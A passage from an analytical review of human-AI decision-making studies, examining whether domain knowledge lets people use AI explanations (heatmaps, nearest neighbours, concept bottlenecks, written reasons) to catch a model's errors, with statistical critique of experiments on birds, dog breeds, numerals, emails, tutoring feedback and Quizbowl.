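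People with opinions are also more likely to overrule a model, so an explanation has more undertrust to reduce. On the forest task, for example, people might have no opinions and follow the model almost every time. Without an explanation, they might accept 22 of the 24 correct predictions and reject one of the eight wrong ones, which makes 23 appropriate decisions. With the persuasive explanation from the table, they would accept one more correct prediction and one more wrong one, so the total would stay at 23. On the reoffending task, the same explanation raises the total from 20 to 23. People miss one more error than before on both tasks, even though the totals make the explanation seem to help only on the familiar one.

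Chen and colleagues' income experiment gives some support to the premise of this example, since people agreed with the model more often when the features they saw had no meaningful names. Asking people for an answer before showing them the prediction may widen the gap between the two tasks, because their first answer about a defendant is an opinion they may want to defend, whereas they are mostly guessing about a plot of land.

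#### Chance and the accuracy of the model

Reoffending depends on future events, whereas the trees on a plot are already there. Models of reoffending are only modestly accurate. A typical one has an area under the curve of about 0.74, which means that if we pick at random one person who reoffended and one who did not, the model gives the person who reoffended a higher risk about 74% of the time.

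Many mistakes by the models that predict reoffending probably come from chance, and explanations can't expose such mistakes even to an expert. This should make it harder for explanations to improve error detection on the reoffending task than on the forest task. If overtrust nevertheless fell more on the reoffending task, chance could not easily account for the difference, and the evidence that domain knowledge helps would be stronger.

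Error-detection rates are also much noisier when the model is more accurate, unless the researchers choose cases so that both tasks contain the same number of errors. Among 32 randomly chosen cases, a model that is right 70% of the time makes about ten errors, and one that is right 90% of the time makes about three. Catching one more error therefore raises a participant's detection rate by about 10 percentage points with the first model and about 33 with the second.

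The two models' errors may also differ in kind. If the forest model was wrong mostly where the features it cited looked normal for spruce, its explanations would not help even a forester catch the errors. Testing foresters on the same plots would show whether this was so.

#### Readability

The forest task may be hard partly because of how it presents information. A participant who doesn't know what a shade index of 220 means may give up on the explanation before thinking about trees. Researchers could test this by replacing the number with "sunny at noon". If explanations then helped, the obstacle would have been the units rather than a lack of knowledge about forests.

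#### Sample size and the number of comparisons

The smaller sample on the forest task also makes an effect there easier to miss. If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 156 people on the reoffending task and 112 on the forest task. If answers varied equally on both tasks, an effect on the forest task would have to be about 18% larger to stand out as clearly from chance.

Testing four explanations against the label-only group on three goals and two tasks takes 24 comparisons, even with only one measure for each goal. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of the 24 would look like a success even if no explanation had any effect. Statistical corrections reduce this risk but make modest real effects harder to detect.

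Counting the goals that an explanation meets on each task can therefore mislead. Suppose feature contributions raise error detection by eight points on the reoffending task, just enough to pass the threshold, and by seven points on the forest task, which is not enough. The explanation would meet the goal on only one task, although its effects on both were almost the same. The four-group test avoids this problem by comparing the sizes of the effects.

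#### Comparing people on the same task

Most of these objections would matter less in a comparison between people on one task than in a comparison between tasks. Researchers can use answers like those in Wang and Yin's entry survey to check whether an explanation helps people more when they report more familiarity with forests. Participants would still be estimating their own familiarity, but differences between the reoffending and forest tasks could no longer explain a difference in overtrust between the more and less familiar groups.

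## Do other pairs of familiar and unfamiliar tasks show the same pattern?

The reoffending and forest cover tasks differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show much about the effect of domain knowledge. Other researchers have compared a familiar task with an unfamiliar one while keeping more of the experiment the same, and their results conflict. People miss more of the AI's errors on most of the unfamiliar tasks, but often this is also true without an explanation. Explanations have a better effect on the familiar task in some pairs and on the unfamiliar task in others.

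### Numerals that people can and can't read

*Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) kept the task the same and changed only the script. Participants judged whether an image classifier had classified handwritten numerals correctly. Half were ordinary digits and half were in Kannada, a script from southern India that few English speakers can read. The 96 participants were native English speakers living in the United States, the United Kingdom or Ireland, and each judged both kinds.

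The explanation was always three nearest neighbours from the training data. Ford and Keane matched the two sets of images on a measure of visual similarity. In each set, the classifier was right on 12 images and wrong on nine. Before each set, participants saw a typical image of every numeral with its name, which gave them a reference for the Kannada numerals. For each image, they rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the classification was correct.

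If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as spotting an error, participants spotted 77% of the errors on ordinary digits and 43% on Kannada numerals. They recognised correct classifications nearly every time for ordinary digits, but only 90% of the time for Kannada numerals. Lack of knowledge was therefore associated with more missed errors and more false alarms.

The percentages probably leave out ratings from participants who couldn't decide. With 96 participants and 12 correct classifications in each set, each set should have 1,152 ratings, but Ford and Keane count 1,144 for digits and 1,097 for Kannada. The missing ones are presumably ratings of 3. If ratings of 3 were also left out for the wrong classifications, participants caught a smaller share of the errors than the reported percentages, especially in Kannada, where the average rating of an error was 3.15.

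These ratings come close to measuring error detection, because researchers can compare each one with the truth. But participants didn't have to accept or reject anything, and their answers had no consequences. Participants' perceptions were also a poor guide to their performance. They rated the explanations of errors 3.71 out of 5 for helpfulness on Kannada numerals and 3.49 on digits, although they missed far more errors in Kannada. They spent about 15 seconds on each error in both sets, and their trust in the classifier did not differ significantly.

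The larger problem is that every participant saw explanations, so the experiment can't show what effect they had. Anyone who reads digits can see that a 3 is not a 5 without looking at the neighbours, and this alone could produce the gap between 77% and 43%. Ford and Keane conclude that explanations did not improve error detection on the unfamiliar numerals, but testing that would require a group without explanations.

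An earlier experiment with ordinary digits, which Ford and Keane describe, did include a group that saw no explanations. People who saw nearest neighbours rated the classifier's errors as less wrong than this group did, though they still recognised them as errors. On this familiar task, the explanations seem to have made mistakes look slightly more acceptable.

### Everyday objects and dog breeds

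In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) did include people who saw no explanation. They asked 320 lay participants to accept or reject a classifier's labels for photographs. One group saw photographs from ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories include many everyday objects. The other group saw only photographs of dogs, which the same classifier had sorted into 120 breeds.

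All participants saw the label and the classifier's confidence in it. Some also saw a heatmap, which colours parts of the picture, and others saw three nearest neighbours from the predicted category. Half of the unaltered photographs had a wrong label, so the researchers reweighted the results to estimate how people would do on the original collections.

On everyday images, a rule that accepts every label above a certain confidence would be right 80.79% of the time. People who saw only the label and the confidence were right 84.79% of the time, and those with heatmaps reached as much as 88.77%. On images of dogs, the rule reached 81.14%, while people with heatmaps did worse, scoring as low as 76.45%. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen suggest that most people are familiar with everyday objects but lack the knowledge to identify dog breeds.

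Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen also report error detection separately. They used three kinds of heatmap. GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation mark the parts of a picture that most influenced the prediction. The main-object heatmap marks the most prominent object without using the classifier, so it does not explain the prediction.

| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Wrong labels rejected, everyday images | Wrong labels rejected, dog breeds |
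|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.8% | 41.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 59.4% | 39.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 60.3% | 32.5% |
| Main-object heatmap | 60.4% | 46.2% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 63.3% | 33.0% |

Heatmaps did not help people catch errors on everyday images, so the gains in overall accuracy there must have come mainly from people accepting more correct labels. On dogs, people who saw the main-object heatmap rejected somewhat more of the wrong labels, but also more of the correct ones (29% instead of 25%). With nearest neighbours, error detection rose by 2.5 points on everyday images and fell by 8.7 points on dogs. This 11.2-point difference is in the direction we would expect if people need domain knowledge for explanations to help them catch errors. But the 2.5-point gain could easily be due to chance, so the result is better evidence that explanations mislead people on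 an unfamiliar task than that they help on a familiar one.

People who saw nearest neighbours rejected only a third of the wrong labels on dogs. They still had the best overall result, 82.88%, because most labels in the original collection are correct.

Dog breeds are also hard to tell apart, which is a separate problem from being unfamiliar. The neighbours often show a breed that looks almost identical to the dog in the photograph, and a heatmap tends to cover much of the body without isolating the feature that distinguishes the breeds. A person could know both breeds by name and still learn nothing from either explanation.

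Participants said before each question whether they knew the category, which allows a rough check on the knowledge account. On everyday images, they were between 0.5 and 6.4 points more accurate on categories they knew, depending on which display they saw. On dogs, the difference was about two points at most, and with three of the five displays participants were slightly less accurate on breeds they knew. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a lack of knowledge about dogs held participants back, although someone can know what a Gordon setter is without being able to tell it from a Bernese mountain dog.

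Eleven machine learning researchers who judged everyday images had no obvious advantage over lay participants. The researchers were right 76.67% of the time with nearest neighbours and 68.00% with GradCAM heatmaps, compared with 76.08% and 72.58% for lay participants. Eleven people are too few to show that expertise in AI doesn't help with this task.

### Everyday objects and birds

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) got nearly the opposite result with a different type of explanation in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*. They showed participants up to five training images from the predicted category and drew boxes around patches that matched patches in the photograph being classified, such as a bird's beak. Participants judged labels for either everyday images or photographs of 200 bird species, and half of the labels were wrong.

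Explanations seemed to help people with birds, the unfamiliar task, but hurt them with everyday images, the familiar one. On birds, people who saw the more successful version of these boxes rejected 53.45% of the wrong labels, compared with 41.22% for people without an explanation. They also rejected more of the correct labels, 14% compared with 10%. On everyday images, people without an explanation were the most accurate, at 81.56%, and the groups with explanations scored between 75.76% and 78.87%.

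However, each explanation came with its own classifier, so the groups also saw different photographs and errors, and some errors may have been easier to spot. The researchers showed another group the same predictions and neighbours with the boxes hidden, which allows a comparison without this problem. Because half of the labels were wrong, each group's error-detection and false-alarm rates can be calculated from its accuracy and how often it rejected labels.

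By this calculation, the boxes raised error detection on birds from about 39% to 53%, and false alarms from about 7% to 14%. On everyday images, they raised error detection only from about 59% to 60%. The boxes made people significantly more accurate on birds but not on everyday images. The improvement on birds is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the claim, that people without domain knowledge can't use the reasons at all.

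A possible explanation is that people can judge some matches without knowing anything about birds. If a box links one patch of background to another, the match is a poor reason to name a species. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen think such boxes made people less confident in the AI. They also think the boxes came with more varied neighbours, which gave people more evidence against a wrong label. General suspicion probably accounts for part of the effect, since people rejected more correct labels too.

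The improvement also depends on half of the labels being wrong. This classifier was right on 83% of the full set of bird photographs. If people caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates on that set, they would be correct about 84% of the time without the boxes and 81% with them.

In the 2022 experiment, all the neighbours came from the predicted species, so they looked like the bird in the photograph even when the prediction was wrong. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead showed one image from each of the five species that the classifier ranked most likely. In an experiment with 60 lay participants, this raised accuracy on birds from 54.55% to 64.58% and reduced over-reliance. A person can see that a photograph looks more like one species than another without having heard of either.

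### How a concept bottleneck model makes a prediction

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison and one of the largest, with 705 participants across two experiments. Participants had to distinguish fraudulent emails from legitimate ones in one experiment, and between two species of sparrow in the other.

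A concept bottleneck model first decides which of a short list of named features, called concepts, are present in a photograph, and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. The concepts form a bottleneck because anything in the photograph that they don't capture has no effect on the prediction.

Bogani and colleagues used six concepts for each task. The first part of the model gives each concept a value from −1 (clearly absent) to 1 (clearly present). The second part multiplies each value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, as in the logistic regression described earlier. In the invented example below, which uses three concepts, a positive total means Savannah sparrow and a negative total means Le Conte's sparrow.

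| Concept | Weight | Value the model assigns | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 1.5 | −0.4 | −0.60 |
| White throat | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Warm-coloured chest | −1.2 | 0.3 | −0.36 |

The total is −0.56, which gives a 36% probability of Savannah sparrow, so the model predicts Le Conte's. If the bird clearly has a striped chest that the model failed to detect, a person using the interactive version can click on that concept to change its value to 1. The concept's contribution becomes 1.50, the total rises to 1.54, and the probability of Savannah sparrow rises to 82%, so the model now predicts the correct species.

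People using the system see each concept as a box that is blue if the model detected it and grey if it didn't. They don't see the exact values or weights shown in this table. Two birds with the same blue boxes can therefore get different predictions, as the instructions warned participants.

### Emails and sparrows

The emails were a familiar subject, but their concepts were open to interpretation. Three concepts, such as a warning about a problem or pressure to act quickly, suggested fraud, and the other three, such as an operational tone or a request for a reply, suggested a legitimate message. The sparrows were unfamiliar, but their concepts, such as a white throat or a striped chest, were easier to see. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed 90% of the time on sparrows and 74% on emails.

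Bogani and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four groups, although they later had to direct some recruits to particular groups in the sparrow experiment. Each participant classified ten items without being told whether their answers were right. In the three groups with AI support, the AI was right on eight of the ten items (80%). The last two columns show how often participants were right.

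| Group | What participants saw | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | The email or photograph | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | The AI's prediction as well | 81% | 79% |
| Concepts | The prediction and the six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Interactive concepts | The same, with concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

The two tasks were about equally difficult without AI, which is an advantage over most of the earlier pairs. Participants were also more confident about emails, choosing the highest confidence rating for 25% of the emails and 12% of the sparrows. But the researchers assumed that people knew more about emails than about sparrows, without measuring it. They also removed the senders' addresses because the model ignored them, which kept participants from using some of the knowledge they would normally apply to emails.

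#### The case for clear concepts

Bogani and colleagues emphasise overall accuracy. On emails, all three groups with AI support were significantly more accurate than people without it, so the concepts did not seem to add much. On sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts were significantly more accurate than unaided people. They conclude that concept bottleneck models are most likely to help when people find the task difficult, the concepts are easy to identify, and people actively use the controls.

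If this is right, a lack of domain knowledge may even make explanations more useful, provided that people can check the concepts by looking. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) seems to support this, but it doesn't show that explanations helped people catch more of the AI's errors. In its factory inspection task, people with no experience of the work found 77.7% of defective products when the AI's predictions came with explanations and 66.4% when they didn't. The AI alone found 92.9%, so people could have found more defects just by agreeing with it more often.

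The same problem affects the result for sparrows. When the AI's prediction was correct, unaided people were right 74% of the time, people who saw only the label 85%, and people who saw the concepts 90%. These gains over unaided people are the only significant differences when the results are split by whether the AI was right. They show that AI support helped people answer correctly when the AI was correct.

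It is also unclear how much the concepts helped beyond the label alone. People who saw the concepts did significantly better than unaided people, while those who saw only the label did not. But the two groups with concepts did not differ significantly from the label-only group, so the true effects of showing concepts and showing only the label may be almost the same.

The instructions may also explain some of the difference. Everyone in the sparrow experiment saw three photographs of each species beforehand. The groups with concepts, unlike the label-only group, also learned which features to look for and which species each feature suggested. They could have used this to tell the birds apart without looking at the model's boxes.

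#### The case for domain knowledge

The claim about domain knowledge concerns the two items that the AI got wrong. On the emails it got wrong, participants who saw only the label were right 55% of the time, and those who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time. This difference is only just significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .047). On the sparrows it got wrong, participants who saw the concepts did about as well as those who saw only the label. The concepts therefore helped participants catch errors on the familiar task but not on the unfamiliar one, even though the sparrow concepts were clearer.

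The four-group test requires this comparison, but the researchers analysed the two tasks separately. Their published estimates allow a rough test. The estimates are in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. When the AI was wrong, seeing the concepts raised the log odds by 0.69 for emails and lowered them by 0.05 for sparrows. The difference is 0.74 with a standard error of about 0.38, which barely passes the usual 5% threshold if it is the only comparison made.

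The interactive groups provide a second test because they saw the same concepts. If concepts help people with domain knowledge catch errors, the interactive email group should have improved too. Its estimated gain over the label-only group was smaller, at 0.40, and not significant. The gain for sparrows was 0.26, so the gains differed by only 0.14, with the same standard error of about 0.38. This is no real evidence that familiarity mattered.

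Even the 68% on emails was not significantly better than what people achieved without any AI. A wrong label can lead people away from an answer they would have got right, and the concepts may have prevented that. This is still better error detection than with the label alone, and it would be useful in practice. But it doesn't show that people learned anything about the email from the explanation that they couldn't have worked out themselves.

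On sparrows, the concepts gave no such protection. The published averages imply that unaided people were right on roughly 70% of the birds that the AI misclassified, and people who saw the concepts on roughly 50%. The difference narrowly misses significance (p = .058) and may make AI support look worse than it was. Bogani and colleagues excluded 196 people from the sparrow experiment for failing attention checks, 130 of them from the unaided group, so those who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive.

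#### Why visible features did not expose the errors

The failure on sparrows is surprising because people who compared the boxes with the bird could have found a feature the model had misread, knowing only what the instructions said about sparrows. When the researchers gave the second part of the model the features listed for each species, it classified all 59 test photographs correctly. The model's mistakes on sparrows therefore came from the first part, which had misread the features.

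Participants who could change the concepts found some of the model's mistakes. On sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and 5% of those it got right. On emails, they changed 22% and 9%. They were better at telling which concepts were wrong in the unfamiliar sparrow task, where they could check by looking. But they left two-thirds of the wrong sparrow concepts unchanged, and people who couldn't change the concepts had less reason to inspect each one.

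The model can also misread a feature and still predict correctly. In a further analysis of sparrows, people who saw concepts without controls tended to reject more correct predictions when the model had misread more features, while people with controls did not. The difference between the two groups was significant, but the trend in the group without controls could have been due to chance.

### The participants who used the controls

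About a third of the people with interactive concepts never changed one, including 30 of the 86 in the sparrow experiment. When Bogani and colleagues left those 30 out, the interactive group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the label (p = .049). This comparison is the main support for their conclusion that interactive concepts can be better than a prediction without an explanation.

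More of the rise in overall accuracy came from cases where the AI was right, although the paper attributes it mainly to cases where the AI was wrong. Accuracy rose from 60% to 65% when the AI was wrong and from 89% to 91% when it was right. But the AI was right four times as often, so those cases added about 1.6 points to overall accuracy, compared with about 1 point from its errors. The advantage over the label-only group was also significant only when the AI was right (p = .031), and the difference on its errors could easily have arisen by chance.

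A more basic weakness of the comparison is that people chose whether to use the controls. Those who did may have been more interested in the task or more willing to study the photographs. The label-only group had no controls, so the researchers could not identify and remove the people who would have ignored them. Participants were also right more often on sparrows where they changed a concept (88%) than on those where they didn't (79%), but they chose which sparrows to do this for.

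Bogani and colleagues accept that self-selection may explain part of the result but doubt that it explains all of it, because excluding the same kind of participant did not produce a comparable improvement on emails. Their own estimates make this argument less convincing. On emails, the interactive group's odds of a right answer were 1.65 times those of people without support before the exclusion and 2.04 times after it. On sparrows, the ratio rose from 1.98 to 2.69. These increases are broadly similar in proportion, as one would expect if the exclusion removed less motivated people from both tasks. An experiment that required some randomly chosen participants to check every concept could separate the effect of the controls from the effect of motivation.

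## On the same task, do people who know more catch more of the AI's errors?

When experts and novices judge the same AI predictions with the same explanations, one group can't catch more errors because its task was easier or its model better. Those differences could have affected the results when Wang and Yin compared reoffending with forest cover. In same-task comparisons so far, people with more knowledge or training mostly resist wrong advice better, but there is much less evidence that explanations are the reason.

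Comparing experts with novices makes it hard to isolate the effect of knowledge, because they also differ in age, interest, confidence and willingness to overrule a machine. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) review earlier research in which experts discounted even good advice and novices followed poor advice. They attribute this mainly to people's confidence in their own competence. In their experiment on personal finance decisions, users who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less of the AI's advice as the session went on, although all of it was appropriate.

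People like these would reject many of an AI's wrong predictions even though they couldn't tell which predictions were wrong, so we also have to check how often they reject correct ones.

### Birders and an AI that was wrong half the time

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested people's knowledge instead of asking them how much they knew. Participants tried to name the family and species of six birds. Three were common, such as the downy woodpecker, and three were hard, such as the female hooded warbler, which looks quite unlike the male. A clustering algorithm sorted the 136 participants by their scores into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. The researchers recruited through birding and conservation groups, and among people whose work involved nature, science or animals, so many of the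 non-experts probably knew something about birds.

Each participant then identified 12 birds from photographs, mostly small ones that are easy to confuse, such as warblers and sparrows. For each one, they named the species, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and answered again. The AI was wrong on six of the 12 birds, although it was right on 86% of the 1,864 test photographs from which the researchers chose them.

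Roughly half of the participants saw written explanations that described features of the bird, such as a yellow belly or a grey head. The others saw three training photographs that the model ranked as most similar, without species names.

The explanations could be faulty too. Morrison and colleagues call an explanation correct if it fits the species that the AI predicted, even when the prediction is wrong. "Matching" and "mismatched" are less confusing terms than "correct" and "incorrect". A written explanation was mismatched if it included a feature that the predicted species doesn't have, such as a grey head for a cerulean warbler. A set of examples was mismatched if at least two of the three photographs didn't show the predicted species. Each participant saw three birds for each combination of right or wrong prediction and matching or mismatched explanation.

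The researchers also varied the tone of the explanations, using words like "definitely" in some and "might be" in others. Tone had no significant effect on how people used the advice.

### Two ratios for people who answer twice

Morrison and colleagues used two measures that Max Schemmer and colleagues had devised for experiments in which people answer before and after seeing the AI's advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of right initial answers that a person keeps when the AI's advice is wrong. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong initial answers that a person corrects when the AI's advice is right.

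Here are two invented participants, each with 12 birds, six of which the AI gets wrong.

| | Participant A | Participant B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right, AI wrong | 4 | 1 |
| Right answers kept | 3 | 0 |
| Relative self-reliance | 3/4 = 75% | 0/1 = 0% |
| First answer wrong, AI right | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 2 | 4 |
| Relative AI reliance | 2/4 = 50% | 4/5 = 80% |
| Birds right before the advice | 6 | 2 |
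| Birds right after the advice | 7 | 5 |

Participant B's self-reliance of 0% is calculated from a single bird. People who know little have few right answers to stick with, so the ratio is least reliable for the group that matters most to the comparison.

Neither ratio measures how many of the AI's errors people catch. Suppose participant B thinks a bird is a wren, the AI calls it a sparrow, and it is actually a warbler. If B rejects the AI's answer, B has caught an error, but the bird counts towards neither ratio because B's first answer was also wrong. Relative self-reliance covers only cases where the person's first answer was right, so they may not have needed the explanation.

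### What the birders did

Experts together with the AI were right more often than the AI, which always scored 50%. Non-experts were not.

| Group | Explanation | Right before the advice | Right after the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Written | 48.2% | 56.9% |
| Experts | Examples | 45.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-experts | Written | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| Non-experts | Examples | 8.3% | 43.0% |

The experts therefore achieved complementary performance. The non-experts gained far more from the AI, but they could have reached 50% by copying every prediction.

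Experts also scored significantly higher on relative self-reliance, with both types of explanation. This is the experiment's main evidence that people who know more resist more of the AI's errors, but it is weaker than it looks because the non-experts named so few birds correctly unaided. The percentages in the table imply that the 53 non-experts got only 46 of their 636 first answers right, and the AI then gave wrong advice on only some of those.

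In the published regression, non-experts who saw mismatched examples with a wrong prediction had an estimated chance of about 2 in 75 of keeping a right answer. The 75 matches the total number of such cases, since 25 non-experts each saw three of these birds, but the group gave only 25 right first answers on all 12 birds. The regression must therefore have included birds that participants never identified correctly, and counted them as failures of self-reliance. Experts would score higher on this measure just by knowing more birds, even if they were no better at keeping their right answers.

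Converted to counts, the estimates imply that experts kept a right answer on 125 of the 498 occasions when the AI was wrong, and non-experts on five of 318. The changes in overall accuracy suggest roughly how many right answers each group started with on those occasions, assuming that few people dropped a right answer the AI agreed with or found the right species only after wrong advice. Experts started with about 175 and kept roughly 70% of them, while non-experts started with about 12 and kept five. Experts were probably better at keeping their right answers, but 12 answers are too few to say by how much.

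The experts' success against the AI depended on its artificially low accuracy. Based on the same counts, if they had behaved the same way with an AI that was right 86% of the time, they would have correctly identified at most about 82% of the birds with written explanations and 75% with examples, both below the AI's own 86%.

### Did the experts use the explanations?

This experiment can show whether people responded differently to matching and mismatched explanations, which at least indicates whether they paid attention to them. It can't serve as the four-group test because everyone saw explanations.

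When the AI was wrong, experts were more likely to keep their own right answer if the examples didn't match the AI's prediction. Their relative self-reliance averaged 0.57 with mismatched examples and 0.29 with examples that matched the wrong prediction. Many experts seem to have given up a right answer because they saw three photographs of the species the AI had named.

One sentence in the 2024 paper states the reverse, that participants overrode wrong advice more often when the explanation was correct. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the estimated effect of a matching explanation is negative (−1.40), which agrees with the experts' averages. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) evidently reanalysed the same 136 people's answers in *Imperfections of XAI*. They report how they coded the variable and conclude that people relied on their own right answers more often when the explanation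 was incorrect.

Written explanations made no such difference. Experts' self-reliance was 0.09 higher with matching descriptions than with mismatched ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions were so short and general that many would fit several species. Even an expert birder would find little to object to in a description of a bird with brown wings and a grey body. One participant complained about such descriptions and wanted the AI to sound more cautious when it gave them.

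Some of the mismatched examples may have helped experts without their having to judge the AI's reasons. In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, but all three of its examples showed Tennessee warblers. Experts who had already answered "Tennessee warbler" could see three birds just like the one in the photograph, which confirmed their answer. Other mismatched sets showed birds of several species. For a Nashville warbler, the examples were a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart. It takes very little knowledge of birds to see that these three look different from each other.

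The photographs may also explain part of the gap. The researchers found ten suitable cases of each kind for each type of explanation, so the comparison uses two small sets of birds. If a bird's nearest neighbours all belong to the wrong species, it probably looks much like that species, and an expert may be less sure of the right answer from the start.

#### Matching explanations and right advice

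When the AI was right, a matching explanation made non-experts more likely to adopt its answer. With examples, their relative AI reliance was 26 percentage points higher when the examples matched, a significant difference. For experts, it was 16 points higher, which was not significant (p = .10). Morrison and colleagues report that matching explanations had a significantly larger effect on non-experts than on experts, for both examples (p = .03) and written explanations (p = .05). The reanalysis, which accounted for each person answering several times, found the same pattern.

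The evidence is weaker for written explanations, where non-experts' relative AI reliance rose by only three points on average. The regressions also have the same flaw as before, because they count an expert who already had the right answer as someone the AI failed to correct.

This result is about accepting right advice, and it can't show that non-experts could judge whether a prediction was right. They may have found three similar photographs more convincing than three different ones. When the advice was wrong, expertise did not significantly change the effect of a matching explanation, but non-experts gave so few right answers that the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference. For example-based explanations, the estimated difference between the groups was −0.73 in log odds with a standard error of 1.28, which is compatible with a large difference in either direction.

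#### Why a good judge of explanations could not have gained

Under this design, nobody could catch errors by checking whether the explanation fitted the prediction, because exactly half of the wrong predictions and exactly half of the right ones had mismatched explanations. A reader who spotted every mismatch would have found fault with 50% of the errors and 50% of the correct predictions, making *h* and *f* equal. Rejecting predictions for their mismatched explanations would have lost as many right answers as it gained.

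Mismatched examples helped the experts keep right answers when the AI was wrong, but also made them less willing to accept its corrections when it was right. The experiment separated the quality of the explanation from the quality of the prediction, which made sense for studying how faulty explanations affect people. In ordinary use, though, the nearest neighbours may well disagree with the prediction more often when it is wrong, and the experts' suspicion of mismatches would then help them catch errors.

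### Trained tutors, with and without explanations

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) included the label-only condition that the bird experiment lacked. Its participants, 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online, judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. They all first read guidelines, according to which good praise is specific and credits the student's effort instead of their ability. Each participant judged 20 responses in each of five conditions. In one condition they had no AI, and in the others they saw a label from the language model GPT-4, either alone, with a written reason, with highlighted words, or with both.

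The label was wrong on four of the 20 responses. Since the task had only two answers, the published over-reliance and under-reliance rates convert directly into error-detection and false-alarm rates.

| What people saw | Wrong labels rejected, tutors | Wrong labels rejected, others | Right labels rejected, tutors | Right labels rejected, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 34.0% | 24.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
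| Label and written reason | 25.0% | 20.3% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| Label and highlights | 34.6% | 20.8% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| Label and both | 28.2% | 16.1% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

Tutors caught more of the AI's errors than the others did with every display, although the difference was not significant with written reasons alone. They also rejected more of the right labels. With the label only, tutors rejected wrong labels 13 percentage points more often than right ones, compared with 11 points for the others. Tutors thus caught more errors mostly because they disagreed with the AI more often, as they were only slightly better at telling wrong labels from right ones.

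Because the AI was usually right, this lowered their accuracy. Across all five conditions, tutors judged 71% of the responses correctly and the others 75%. Both groups would have scored 80% by accepting every label.

Explanations did not consistently help the tutors more than the others, as they should have if domain knowledge helps people use explanations to catch errors. Compared with the label alone, written reasons lowered error detection by 9.0 points among tutors and 4.2 points among the others. Highlights raised it by 0.6 points among tutors and lowered it by 3.7 among the others. Written reasons and highlights together lowered it by 5.8 points among tutors and 8.4 among the others. The effect was therefore worse for tutors in one comparison and better in two, by less than five points each time. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the effect of explanations differed between the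 groups, but each of these averages has a standard error of about three or four points, so differences of this size could easily be noise.

With both groups combined, written reasons significantly increased over-reliance (p = .004). Participants seem to have spent time on the explanations. Tutors took about six seconds on a response with only a label and 10 to 12 seconds on one that also had an explanation.

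The experiment isn't a good test of the claim, because the tutors' training gave them no measurable advantage at the task. Without AI, they judged 69.6% of the responses correctly, compared with 71.4% for the others. The guidelines at the start may have taught everyone what they needed, or training as a tutor may have little to do with grading praise by these rules. The tutors were also younger, with an average age of 22, compared with 39 for the others.

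The experiment shows that people with relevant training can reject more of an AI's errors than other people without being better at the task. If it had reported only over-reliance, the tutors would have looked like the better judges. Some of the birders' resistance to wrong advice could have the same cause, though the bird test clearly showed that the experts knew more.

### Trivia players

*What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) studied people with real differences in knowledge and varied the amount of help they received. Participants played Quizbowl, a trivia game in which players hear or read a question word by word, with clues that start hard and become easier. A player can interrupt at any point to answer, gaining ten points for a right answer and losing five for a wrong one. People who know a lot can answer early, but everyone has to decide how much evidence is enough.

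The players had a computer teammate that searched Wikipedia and old questions for the best match. The screen could show the computer's ten best guesses with a score for each, passages from those sources that supported the top guess, and highlights on the important words in the question. The researchers switched these three displays on and off at random, so each player saw different combinations and sometimes none. The analysis covered 30 Quizbowl enthusiasts, who answered 1,983 questions, and 30 novices from a crowdwork site, who answered 600.

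Novices waited much longer than experts before answering when they had no help from the computer. With its help, they answered at about the same point in the question as experts but were right less often. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the computer too much and could not tell useful help from misleading help, while experts ignored its bad suggestions.

Experts and novices also benefited from different displays. Highlights helped experts most, and the supporting passages helped novices most. Experts gained more from seeing passages and highlights together, but novices did not. This may reflect experts' practice at Quizbowl rather than their knowledge of the subjects. The screen resembled a website on which many Quizbowl players practise, and Feng and Boyd-Graber suspect that experienced players knew when they could safely look away from the question. Someone who knew just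 as much history or literature but had never played the game could lack that skill.

Two of the questions show how the passages could help a knowledgeable player. One asked for an essay whose author had refused to pay a tax that supported the Mexican-American War. The computer displayed a passage about Henry David Thoreau's refusal to pay and his night in jail. Three experts who saw it correctly answered "Civil Disobedience" before they had read half of the question. The earliest correct answer from an expert without the passage came after 72% of the question. The experts without the passage presumably knew the essay too, but the passage brought it to mind sooner for those who saw it.

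The other question was about a book with a preface by Andreas Osiander, and the computer correctly guessed Copernicus. Its supporting passage mentioned that Copernicus did not write the preface to his book. This supported the guess, since the question had already attributed the preface to someone else. But three experts raised a false alarm, rejecting the guess and giving a different answer. Feng and Boyd-Graber think the word "not" confused the experts.

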